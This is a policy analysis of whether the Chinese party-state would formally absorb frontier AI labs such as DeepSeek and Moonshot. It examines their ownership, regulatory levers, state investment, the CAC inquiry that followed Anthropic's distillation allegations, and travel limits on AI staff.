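# Would Beijing formally absorb China's frontier AI labs as AGI nears?

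## The labs, the party-state and what absorption would mean

China's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models come mostly from companies owned by private founders and investors. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet groups with AI teams. All seven are frontier labs, meaning organisations that train models near the limit of current capability. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Z.ai are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.

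The Chinese state already has great power over these firms. Whether it would take them over as AGI comes closer depends a good deal on what counts as a takeover.

### The labs

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its R1 model made Chinese AI famous abroad in early 2025. Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026) called that a record for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Z.ai, known in Chinese as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019. Yan Junjie co-founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021.

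The internet groups are older and far larger. Alibaba, the shopping and cloud company, builds the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, builds Doubao, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, builds Hunyuan.

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) is the fullest public account of who owns the start-ups. It traces each shareholder in China's company registry to its ultimate owners as of 6 August 2026, and is the source of the founder stakes for the four start-ups in the table.

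| Lab | Type of owner | Founder control | Stock listing, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder, technology companies, some state investors | Liang Wenfeng: 81.6% economic interest (August, before a further funding round in October) | None; Shanghai possible in 2027 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Founder, venture funds, Tencent, Alibaba, state-linked funds | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% (August) | None by mid-October; confidential Hong Kong filing in September |
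| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Founding group, technology companies, Tsinghua University, some state money | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% (prospectus) | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Founder, Alibaba, Tencent, public shareholders | Yan Junjie: 22.7% of shares (July), but 72.1% of votes at listing | Hong Kong, since January 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Public shareholders | No majority holder; a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | New York and Hong Kong |
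| ByteDance (Doubao) | Global investors, staff, founder | Zhang Yiming: large minority stake | None |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Public shareholders | Pony Ma: minority stake | Hong Kong |

Some of these entries will go out of date. According to Caixin Global's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026), Yang held 79% of Moonshot's Chinese company in April, so his share fell by more than a quarter in four months. The company's registered capital then rose about fivefold in September, according to registry data cited in 格隆汇's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026), and this may have changed his stake again. Osawa relayed news of the filing in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. A month later, Moonshot's executives were still in settlement talks with shareholders who say the founders enriched themselves unjustly when they set the company up, according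 to 李's *月之暗面高層與股東商討和解涉IPO* (2026). The report that DeepSeek plans to list comes from unnamed people who spoke to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026).

The rivals also have financial ties to one another. WireScreen found that Tencent had invested in all five of the start-ups in its study, the fifth being StepFun, a Shanghai lab with several state investors. Alibaba has invested in three of them. If the state wanted to merge the labs, it would find the same few shareholders in almost all of them.

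### The party-state

The Chinese Communist Party sits above the government. Its top leaders, the Politburo Standing Committee, set overall policy. Ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, turn that policy into rules and budgets. The party's personnel department picks the ministers and the heads of the most important state companies. "Party-state" is the usual term for the party and government considered as one actor.

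Six government bodies matter most to the labs:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes the rules on algorithms and generative AI and keeps the register of algorithms.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls and much of the regime for foreign investment, so it has a say when Chinese technology goes abroad.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, guides investment and large infrastructure, data centres included.
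- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as owner of the central state companies and supervises their managers.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after industrial policy for chips, telecoms and software, and many technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and coordinated China's first national AI plan, from 2017.

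The party-state contains many competing agencies and local governments, so treating it as one actor is slightly inaccurate. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes fierce competition among the ministries. The science ministry led on AI until about 2020, the CAC overtook it during the crackdown on technology companies that followed, and the NDRC gained ground after the leadership concluded from ChatGPT that China had fallen behind. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) shows provinces and cities competing for talent and putting money into favoured industries, while the state lays out national infrastructure (power stations, data centres and chip factories) for firms to compete on. A report that "Beijing" wants something from a lab may therefore describe what a single agency wants, or what a city government with a fund to invest wants.

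### Five steps of control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a continuum that begins with much milder measures, such as licences for computing power and rules on priority access. It helps to divide this continuum into five steps, each with a test that an outsider could apply.

1. General regulation. The rules bind every firm of a given kind. The CAC's measures on generative AI of July 2023 are an example: scholars and companies had objected to the draft, which demanded that all training data and output be true and accurate, and the final text was softer. The test is a published rule that would fall equally on a competitor offering the same service.

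2. Day-to-day steering. Officials push a particular firm towards a particular choice, using guidance, contracts, subsidies or an approval that the firm needs. Before it filed for its listing, Moonshot dismantled the overseas holding company through which it had raised dollars, and it brought in state-backed investors in the hope of winning regulators' consent, as 杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, relayed from the Financial Times. The test is a change of course after official pressure, where the firm could still have refused and paid a price (for Moonshot, a delayed or lost listing).

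3. Minority state shares with special rights. A state body takes a small stake, often about 1%, that carries a board seat or a veto. This is the "golden share". State entities acquired board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, according to Singer and Sheehan. The test is a right, visible in company filings or a shareholder agreement, that is out of proportion to the money. A big passive holding fails it.

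4. State command over compute, staff and releases. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. Here an official body, and no longer the lab's own managers, decides how much compute the lab gets and for what purpose, which researchers may travel or resign, and whether a finished model goes out. The test is a binding order to a named lab or named people which the managers have no lawful way to decline. A lab may be under command in one of these matters and free in the others, so any claim of state command ought to specify which.

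5. Majority ownership or merger into a state body. The test is any one of three events: state bodies acting together come to hold more than half the votes; the lab's legal entity disappears into a state company or institute; or SASAC or the party's personnel department gains the formal power to appoint the lab's chief executive, as happens in central state companies.

Only the fifth step is absorption. In the other four, the private owners remain, even if they have little left to decide. The steps are ranked by how deeply the state intervenes in the firm, but Beijing need not take them in sequence. It could issue a binding order about one model to a lab in which it holds no shares.

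Real companies do not always fit these steps neatly. A national AI fund owns 0.28% of DeepSeek, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that it was the only investor in the June 2026 round to keep voting rights. That privilege means DeepSeek passes the test for the third step, but only just, because the fund's vote is too small to override Liang's, whereas a veto would let it block him.

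Moonshot is the opposite case. WireScreen traced 18.1% of its Chinese company to eighteen government bodies, about sixty-five times the state fund's share of DeepSeek. The national pension fund has 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7%, SASAC 1.3%, the city government of Yangzhou about 1%, and the smallest holder, a district office, 0.1%. None of the eighteen is among the company's thirteen direct shareholders; each holds its stake through funds and partnerships. The pension fund, which is looking for returns, and Yangzhou, a mid-sized city in Jiangsu, have no obvious common plan for AGI, and WireScreen's findings don't show that any of the eighteen has a special right. On this evidence, Moonshot has far more state money than DeepSeek but does not meet the test for the third step.

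In a one-party state, the party could instruct all eighteen shareholders to vote as a bloc tomorrow. That possibility makes the behavior of such shareholders worth watching, but it is a poor reason to count their holdings as control before they have acted together.

Even the size of "the state's share" depends on which shareholders are counted as the state. WireScreen found no government body on Moonshot's register, while Yicai Global (2026) reported in May that state-owned companies, including China Mobile, had appeared on the shareholder list. Both can be right because WireScreen records state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%) separately from government bodies, and declines to add the figures together.

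### Why "nationalisation" misleads

Nationalising a company ordinarily means transferring its title from private owners to the state. That definition suits a railway or a coal mine, where the owner also runs the business. In Chinese AI, ownership and control have separated, as the founders' own holdings show. WireScreen distinguishes the shares registered in a person's name, the economic interest they hold once every intermediate company is traced, and their votes. Until April 2026 Liang, who ran DeepSeek, had only 1% of its registered capital in his own name, so the first line of the register made him look like a minor shareholder. Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* reported that he then raised this to 34%. His economic interest, most of it held through other entities, was 81.6% in August. In June, the outside investors other than the state fund had to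 invest through a partnership that he manages.

The state could also own most of a lab without controlling it, or control it without owning any of it. If Beijing bought 51% of DeepSeek on the terms Tencent accepted in June, with no votes and a five-year lock-up, newspapers would call it nationalisation, but Liang would still decide what to train and when to publish. If Beijing instead bought nothing but decided which chips DeepSeek may use, which of its researchers may leave and which models it may release, Liang would still own the company, but the state would make the decisions that matter for AGI. State investors supplied 27% of the money in DeepSeek's October round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed the figure from The Information. That percentage alone is not enough to tell which of these two situations is closer.

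The Cairo Review similarly argues that what matters is who has custody of a model, who can authorise its release, who gets access and who makes the final decision, and that Beijing can settle all of this "without changing the nameplate on the door". But the essay still writes of "soft" and "functional" nationalisation, and its "soft" category includes an American scheme under which labs may volunteer to show the government a model before release. A term that covers everything from voluntary testing to expropriation is no use for prediction, because almost any outcome would fit it. The five steps are less detailed than the essay's account of decision rights, but a forecast that uses them can be proved wrong.

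Even if state command can do most of what absorption does, the distinction matters, partly because ownership settles questions that command leaves open: who keeps the profits, who chooses the next chief executive, and whether rival labs have to pool their staff and secrets. Orders are also easier to reverse. A ministry can drop a travel restriction in an afternoon, but nobody can easily split a merged lab back into its original companies.

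Absorption and state command also leave very different traces. A change of majority ownership shows up in the company registry. For Z.ai and MiniMax it would come out sooner, because Hong Kong's takeover code normally obliges anyone who reaches 30% of a listed company's votes to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares. An instruction to hold back a model may leave no public record. If no one has reported an absorption, very probably none has taken place. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that the state isn't commanding a lab, and outsiders will tend to learn of such command late, through leaks or because an expected release doesn't happen.

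## How Beijing controls labs without owning them

The main argument against absorption is that Beijing would gain little from it, because it can already make private labs do most of what it wants. The Cairo Review calls this "steering before seizure". In its account, officials would first tighten a stubborn lab's licences, ration its compute and send it direct instructions, and would nationalise a firm only if it was both central and unmanageable. The strength of this argument depends on how well Beijing's tools of control work, and some are much stronger than others.

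### The levers

A lab must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. The 2023 measures on generative AI require any provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people to assess its security and file its algorithm. The CAC had already applied the same criterion to recommendation feeds in 2022 (law firm Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026). The lab sends the CAC's provincial office a dossier on its training data, keyword filters and test results. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must write at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably and refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. If a lab launches without filing, the CAC can order it to correct the fault and then to suspend the service.

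By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Apps that only call a filed model register with a local office instead, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Enforcement has become stricter. A campaign that began in April 2026 had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents by July, and *人工智能月刊* (2026), by the law firm Merits & Tree, lists failure to file among the campaign's first targets. Huawei now checks for a filing before it lets a generative AI app into its store, so an unfiled product can lose its customers even if no official acts against the company.

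The party has its own channel into companies, the party cell. The party's constitution calls for one wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to give the cell what it needs to operate. In a state company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but a cell in a private company has no such right. It holds meetings, passes on party policy and monitors whether the firm obeys the law. A founder who obstructed it would break the law and lose goodwill in the city government, which would probably hurt him more. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have had party committees for years. But well-documented cases of a committee overruling managers about a model are hard to find, so a cell looks more useful for learning what goes on in a lab than for running it.

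A golden share gives the state a formal say in a company's decisions. Weibo, the microblogging company, is a well-documented example. In 2020 a subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC set up with the finance ministry, paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1% of the Weibo subsidiary that holds key Chinese licences. According to Weibo's annual reports, the stake came with the right to appoint a director and a veto over certain content decisions and some future fundraising. These rights come from the subsidiary's articles of association, so they don't depend on the size of the stake. ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary accepted a similar 1% investor in 2021, with one of three board seats. A company could in theory decline to sell, but the buyer has ties to the regulator that supervises the company's services. Once it holds the share, the state can block a decision but can't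 make one, because a single director has no majority.

Much of the pressure is informal. A ministry or a city government can call executives in for a talk, known as *yuetan*, or pass on a preference by telephone. Officials expect executives who are called in to attend, explain themselves and promise to fix the problem. Ignoring informal advice may not be an offence, but the official who gave it may have a say in the next approval the company needs. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The CAC did this without publishing a rule.

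State planners and cities also influence labs through compute. Yu describes how procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance push state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia, guaranteeing Huawei and other domestic chipmakers a minimum level of demand. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's new five-year plan, the consultant Kendra Schaefer describes a national network meant to pool computing power and send work to underused data centres. Cities add subsidies, such as the vouchers that Shanghai's economic and information commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) offers towards rented computing power, the use of other firms' models and the purchase of training data. A lab that turns down this help mostly loses a discount, since it can still rent from a private cloud. The state would have far more leverage if its data centres held chips that labs could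 not get elsewhere.

State contracts also give Beijing leverage over labs. In *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*, Johnson (2025) argues that firms such as DeepSeek will increasingly have to share data, follow public procurement standards and coordinate their research with state priorities. He points to a 2025 intellectual-property plan that requires companies joining major state projects to contribute their own intellectual property to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. A lab can stay out, but it then loses contracts, capital and access to state data. That would hurt a firm that sells to ministries and state banks much more than one that relies on consumers and foreign developers.

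Beijing's harshest tool is a data or cybersecurity review. A company needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it sends what the law calls "important data" abroad, and a platform with personal information on more than a million users must pass a review before it lists in a foreign country. Didi, the ride-hailing company, listed in New York in June 2021, reportedly against the CAC's advice. Within days the CAC opened a review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, which did not return for about eighteen months. The CAC eventually fined Didi 8 billion yuan, and the company left the New York exchange, but the state never took it over.

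### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

A foreign company's report prompted Beijing to use several of these levers at once in September 2026. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused seven Chinese labs of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission, a practice known as illicit distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the more damaging allegation that two of the labs, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept exchanges as training material. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

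Some of those requests would worry any Chinese security official. One user gave Moonshot's model surveillance data on one person, collected from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. Anthropic judged that this user probably had ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau used DeepSeek, which sent their requests on to Claude.

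Anthropic published its report on 10 September. Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported that the CAC was investigating. Stan (2026) writes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the CAC summoned all seven companies, then quickly narrowed its attention to DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), relaying Western press reports in *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題*, said the CAC sent staff to both firms' offices to question executives and employees and find out how serious the leak was. When the story broke, the CAC had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented. No outcome appears to have become public by early December.

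Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, against 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek, yet Alibaba was not the CAC's focus. This suggests that the CAC cared much more about Chinese data reaching an American company than about Chinese labs copying an American model. It can threaten the labs with penalties under the personal-information law, which for serious breaches include fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover, suspension of the business and bans on individual managers. For a young lab, suspension is probably a greater danger than a fine.

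This episode supports the case for steering, because the CAC needed no shares to summon seven companies and send officials into two of them in under two weeks. But it also exposes a weakness, since the CAC apparently learned of the problem from Anthropic, a foreign competitor, after the relaying had gone on for weeks. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, and its account of what the labs did remains an allegation. Officials may also have known more than they showed. American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies said on 8 September that Chinese firms' distillation might be happening with Beijing's knowledge. Beijing could have known that labs copy Claude, however, without knowing that they send it police files. If the CAC had known about the files, it is hard to see why it would have waited for Anthropic to publish before acting.

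### What steering cannot reach

Steering works best when Beijing wants to stop something. Officials can check fairly easily whether a company has obeyed a ban on a chip purchase, a product launch or a foreign listing. Making a lab do something difficult is much harder, because outsiders can't tell how good the result would have been with full effort. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the model. If officials suspected that the engineers had given up too early, they would have had trouble proving it.

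A majority stake would not have settled that question either. Owners can replace a chief executive and change pay, but they can't order a research breakthrough. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalised lab could fall behind if its best researchers left, even with privileged access to state compute.

A bigger problem for the argument, especially as AGI nears, is that Beijing may not know what a lab has built. The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in China and exempt models a company develops and keeps in-house. The tests required for a filing are mostly about content, such as politics, discrimination and privacy. A lab could therefore have a far stronger model in-house without having to file it with the CAC. Party members on the staff might mention it, and a state investor with a board seat might ask, but neither is a reliable way to find out.

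Ownership would help here, but less than one might expect. A majority owner can demand internal reports, appoint the managers who write them and send its own engineers to look. But Chinese state owners have missed a great deal in companies they formally controlled. Tsinghua University's holding company owned 51% of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup when the group defaulted on its bonds in 2020. Party investigators later accused the group's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, of running the state company as a private fiefdom, and a court convicted him of embezzlement in 2025. State ownership also didn't prevent the leaks that Anthropic describes. In one, an engineer building an internal system for a major state company typed live passwords and internal code into Moonshot's chatbot.

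Beijing could also require labs to report large training runs and the results of internal tests, and send inspectors to check. The Biden administration imposed a similar reporting requirement on American developers in 2023. If Beijing lacks only information, these measures would be a cheaper and more sensible first step than buying the labs.

Conflicts among agencies are harder to fix by either method. The CAC worries about data and public opinion, while the NDRC wants growth and domestic chips, so one office may tell a lab to catch up with the Americans while another tells it to do so without American hardware. The balance between control and growth also swings over time, as Singer and Sheehan trace. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, writing for DigiChina, describes the new five-year plan's "trigger-based" approach, under which regulators let a technology develop and step in once its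 risks become concrete. She notes that sharp swings of this kind can frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

A single state owner would have clear authority to choose managers and divide the work. But the CAC would still regulate the merged lab's products, and the NDRC would still have views on its data centres, as they do with existing state companies. Only the top leadership can settle disputes between ministries, and it can already do that for a private lab.

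Local governments further complicate central control because they want their own companies to win. The Beijing municipal government celebrates the city's more than 200 registered models, about 30% of the national total, in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, published a draft regulation to promote its AI industry in July. Schaefer describes local officials racing to build data centres to meet targets, often with little regard for demand. Yet the CAC depends on local offices, including Beijing's, to register apps and carry out much of its clean-up campaign.

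Central ownership would weaken the bond between a city and its local champion, since the city would lose its say over the company's management and perhaps some tax revenue. Ownership by a city fund would strengthen that bond, because the city would then be regulating its own property. A state takeover could take either form, but only central ownership would give Beijing more control.

### Managed pluralism and the private economy

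Yu calls the system that these levers serve "managed pluralism." She starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." The state provides the infrastructure, and several firms compete on it within limits that the state sets and can change. The firms are real rivals, though not independent in the way an American company might be, and officials don't need to choose in advance which of them has the right idea.

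Competition also helps officials learn what labs might not tell them. If Moonshot releases a model that can do something DeepSeek has called impossible with the available chips, officials have reason to doubt DeepSeek's claim without inspecting the lab. A merger would give the state better access to one lab's files but remove the rivals it could use to judge that lab's excuses. This is a strong reason to keep several separate labs, because officials understand the technology less well than the people they supervise.

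Party doctrine also leans toward control without ownership. Since 2002 the party has promised to "unwaveringly" develop the public economy and to "unwaveringly" encourage, support and guide the private one. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, wrote both promises into law. It gives private firms a claim to equal market access, restricts arbitrary fees and penalties, and supports capable firms in leading major national research projects. It also places the private economy under party leadership.

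Analysts disagree about what the law means for the labs. The Cairo Review takes it as evidence that Beijing still sees private firms as a lasting part of the economy. Johnson counts it among the tools that bind nominally private companies to the state, and notes that when the law came out, state media held up DeepSeek as a model of the innovative firms eligible for strategic financing. These readings can be compatible, since a government can want private firms to prosper and still expect service in return. The new five-year plan combines the two aims. Ben Murphy, a Georgetown University specialist in translating Chinese policy, points out in DigiChina that the plan offers leading companies more freedom over technical methods, partners and spending on state-funded projects.

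None of this would protect a lab that Beijing had decided to take. The 2025 law itself allows the state to expropriate property in the public interest if it follows legal procedure and pays fair compensation, and Chinese courts cannot overrule the party leadership on national security. The law deters seizure mainly because Beijing wrote it to reassure entrepreneurs and investors after the crackdown on technology companies, and seizing DeepSeek would give every other founder in the country reason to doubt that reassurance.

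## Signs so far: state shares, travel limits and blocked deals

The Chinese state became more involved with the labs in 2026. State companies put tens of billions of yuan into DeepSeek, officials began vetting foreign trips by researchers at private firms, and the planning agency undid an American takeover of a Chinese-founded start-up. Some of this looks like groundwork for absorption, but the same measures also keep technology and expertise away from the United States. If they do that well enough, Beijing has less reason to take the labs over.

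The table shows which step of state control each move reaches, based on public evidence. Step 1 is general regulation, step 3 is a minority state share with special rights, step 4 is state command over compute, staff or releases, and step 5 is absorption.

| Move | Date | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund buys a small voting stake in DeepSeek | June and October 2026 | 3, barely |
| State companies buy non-voting interests in DeepSeek | October 2026 | None: a passive investment |
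| National AI fund invests in other AI companies | By October 2026 | None on current evidence |
| Officials require approval for foreign trips by top AI staff, later also by some relatives | Reported May and September 2026 | 4, for travel only |
| State Council rules on leaving and entering China | In force 15 September 2026 | 1 |
| Order to Meta to give up the start-up Manus | April 2026 | 1, applied to a single deal |
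| Rules on overseas deals and investment | June 2026 | 1 |

### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek took no outside capital until June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round with around 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Earlier speculation was that the Big Fund, the state's main investor in chips, would lead it. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The national AI fund contributed just under 1 billion, or 2% of the total.

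DeepSeek has never announced this round. The best evidence of its price is a stock-exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, described in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). A Korrun subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a venture fund that had spent 2.9 billion yuan on an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. That implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company, so a 1 billion yuan stake would be 0.285%.

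The AI fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan. At the same price, that should have bought 0.28%, which is the stake the company registry showed in July, so the state appears to have paid what other investors did. The round's valuation of 351 billion yuan is an estimate, because the filing doesn't make clear whether the venture fund bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them. Press estimates ranged from about 330 billion to 400 billion yuan.

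The October round was twice as large and included far more state money. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan. State investors supplied 27% of the money. China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, CITIC Securities and China Life each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan, according to 智东西, and the AI fund added 1 billion. Tencent and CATL were still the largest investors, with 10 billion each. Across both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and state investors about 19%.

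DeepSeek had doubled its target partway through the October round, partly because chips were becoming more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what buyers pay in most countries. American export controls keep these chips scarce in China, so the controls may have helped bring state investors into DeepSeek.

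Very little control came with the money. After a change in the registry on 17 November, DeepSeek had five direct shareholders, which 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists:

| Shareholder | Share | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.70% | Partnership, mostly Liang's by inference |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Himself |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.27% | Outside investors of the October round |
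| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.04% | Outside investors of the June round |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The state |

Chengyan and Chengli are limited partnerships, in which investors supply the capital and a general partner makes the decisions. The same small consulting company is general partner of both, and Liang owns 99% of it (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). When the October investors came in, the consulting company's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*), but it still decides how Chengyan votes. China Mobile, which has 7.65% of the partnership and so about 1.3% of DeepSeek, has no vote.

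Liang therefore controls 49.9% of the votes without counting Ningbo Cheng'en. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts his total economic interest at 67.42%. He holds 25.60% in his own name, so nearly all the rest must come through Cheng'en, which would mean he owns about 84% of that partnership. If he also directs its vote, as seems likely, he controls all of DeepSeek except the AI fund's 0.39%.

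### What a small stake can command

Under China's Company Law, the AI fund's 0.39% stake is too small to carry or block shareholder decisions at DeepSeek, a limited company. Ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, and a merger, a capital increase or a change to the articles of association needs two-thirds. Even calling an extraordinary shareholders' meeting takes a tenth of the votes. A private agreement could give the fund a veto, but nobody has reported one.

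As a direct shareholder, the fund has a legal right to read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and the financial reports, and it may ask to inspect the account books. China Mobile and the other state companies own part of a partnership, so they have no such direct claim on DeepSeek. Officials couldn't learn what a model can do from the account books, but they could see what DeepSeek spends on chips and electricity, which is a rough guide to the size of its training runs. The fund could lose some of this access if DeepSeek lists, because shareholders in a joint-stock company normally need at least 3% of the shares to inspect the books.

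State investors together hold an economic interest of about 5% in DeepSeek. Roughly 4.7% came from the October investment, and about 0.2% is what remains of the AI fund's June stake. Small indirect holdings would raise the total slightly. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) found that several large state banks acquired tiny stakes in DeepSeek in June through a national fund for green development. The state's share of the money rose from 2% to 27%, which entitles it to more of DeepSeek's profits but gives it hardly any more votes.

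The state didn't dictate the terms either. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that one state-owned investor stayed out of the October round because it was unwilling to invest through the holding structure. Others asked for better conditions and were mostly told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also checked each fund's backers and turned away at least one investor. The party leadership could surely have overruled Liang on any of this, but apparently didn't try.

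The 27% also looks less striking beside the rest of Chinese venture finance. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Those figures cover commitments to investment funds, so they are only loosely comparable with a single company's round, but they suggest that a Chinese start-up would be unlikely to raise $16 billion without any state money.

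### The national AI fund

The industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, almost all of it from the third phase of the Big Fund, China's chip fund. The AI fund may invest only in AI and has a life of thirteen years. The Big Fund was supposed to lead DeepSeek's first round, but instead took part indirectly, through the AI fund, and on a much smaller scale.

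The fund has never published a list of its holdings. On 19 October an industry ministry official, Wei Wei, told a press conference that the fund had backed a number of good projects, but he named none. 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) compiles about sixteen investments from registry entries and press reports. The fund led a Moonshot round of more than $3.5 billion. It paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, and it owns 0.80% of iFlytek, which is best known for speech recognition. Among the stakes with published figures, the largest by percentage appears to be 8.95% of Chaitin, a security company.

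After 21 months, the fund's known spending totals about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of its capital. The actual total may be much higher, since the fund's contribution to the Moonshot round isn't public. But its stakes in model developers are too small to give it any control by themselves, and there is no sign that they carry special rights, except at DeepSeek.

The fund is too small to take over the labs. At DeepSeek's October valuation, all 60 billion yuan would buy a little under 10% of the company. A 51% stake would cost about 314 billion yuan, more than five times the entire fund. Beijing could find more money or force a lower price, but it wouldn't need the fund to do either.

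China Mobile's motives also look mostly commercial. It has a separate 26 billion yuan fund that invests in AI, robotics and quantum companies useful to its business, and some of them later develop products with it. As a telecoms operator with a large cloud business, it has obvious reasons to want a closer relationship with DeepSeek, whether or not the party tells it to.

Someone who expects a takeover can point to the state's growing role. The state's share of the money rose more than tenfold between June and October, and the AI fund may still have most of its capital and more than a decade to spend it. The fund also got a vote, which Tencent did not, even though Tencent invested about ten times as much in the June round. As a DeepSeek shareholder, the state can ask for more.

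This is a fair point about the AI fund, but it doesn't explain why the other state investors gave up their votes. A buyer who wants control later has good reason to ask for votes and board seats early, while the company still needs cash. DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai, and 刘 relays market reports that DeepSeek plans to submit its prospectus by the end of 2026. A listing would give regulators another approval to withhold. It would also bring in many ordinary Chinese shareholders, whom the state would have to compensate or disappoint if it took over the company. Allowing the listing would be an odd choice for a government that expected to absorb DeepSeek within a year or two.

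### Who may leave the country

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies, and in some cases their families (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Officials were now applying such limits to employees of private firms as well.

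On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had begun telling founders of well-known start-ups and heads of strategically important companies about wider travel limits. Under these limits, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for a short trip. This is not a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the same rule covers every family. The authorities plan to add more people over time. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and Beijing hasn't confirmed the report.

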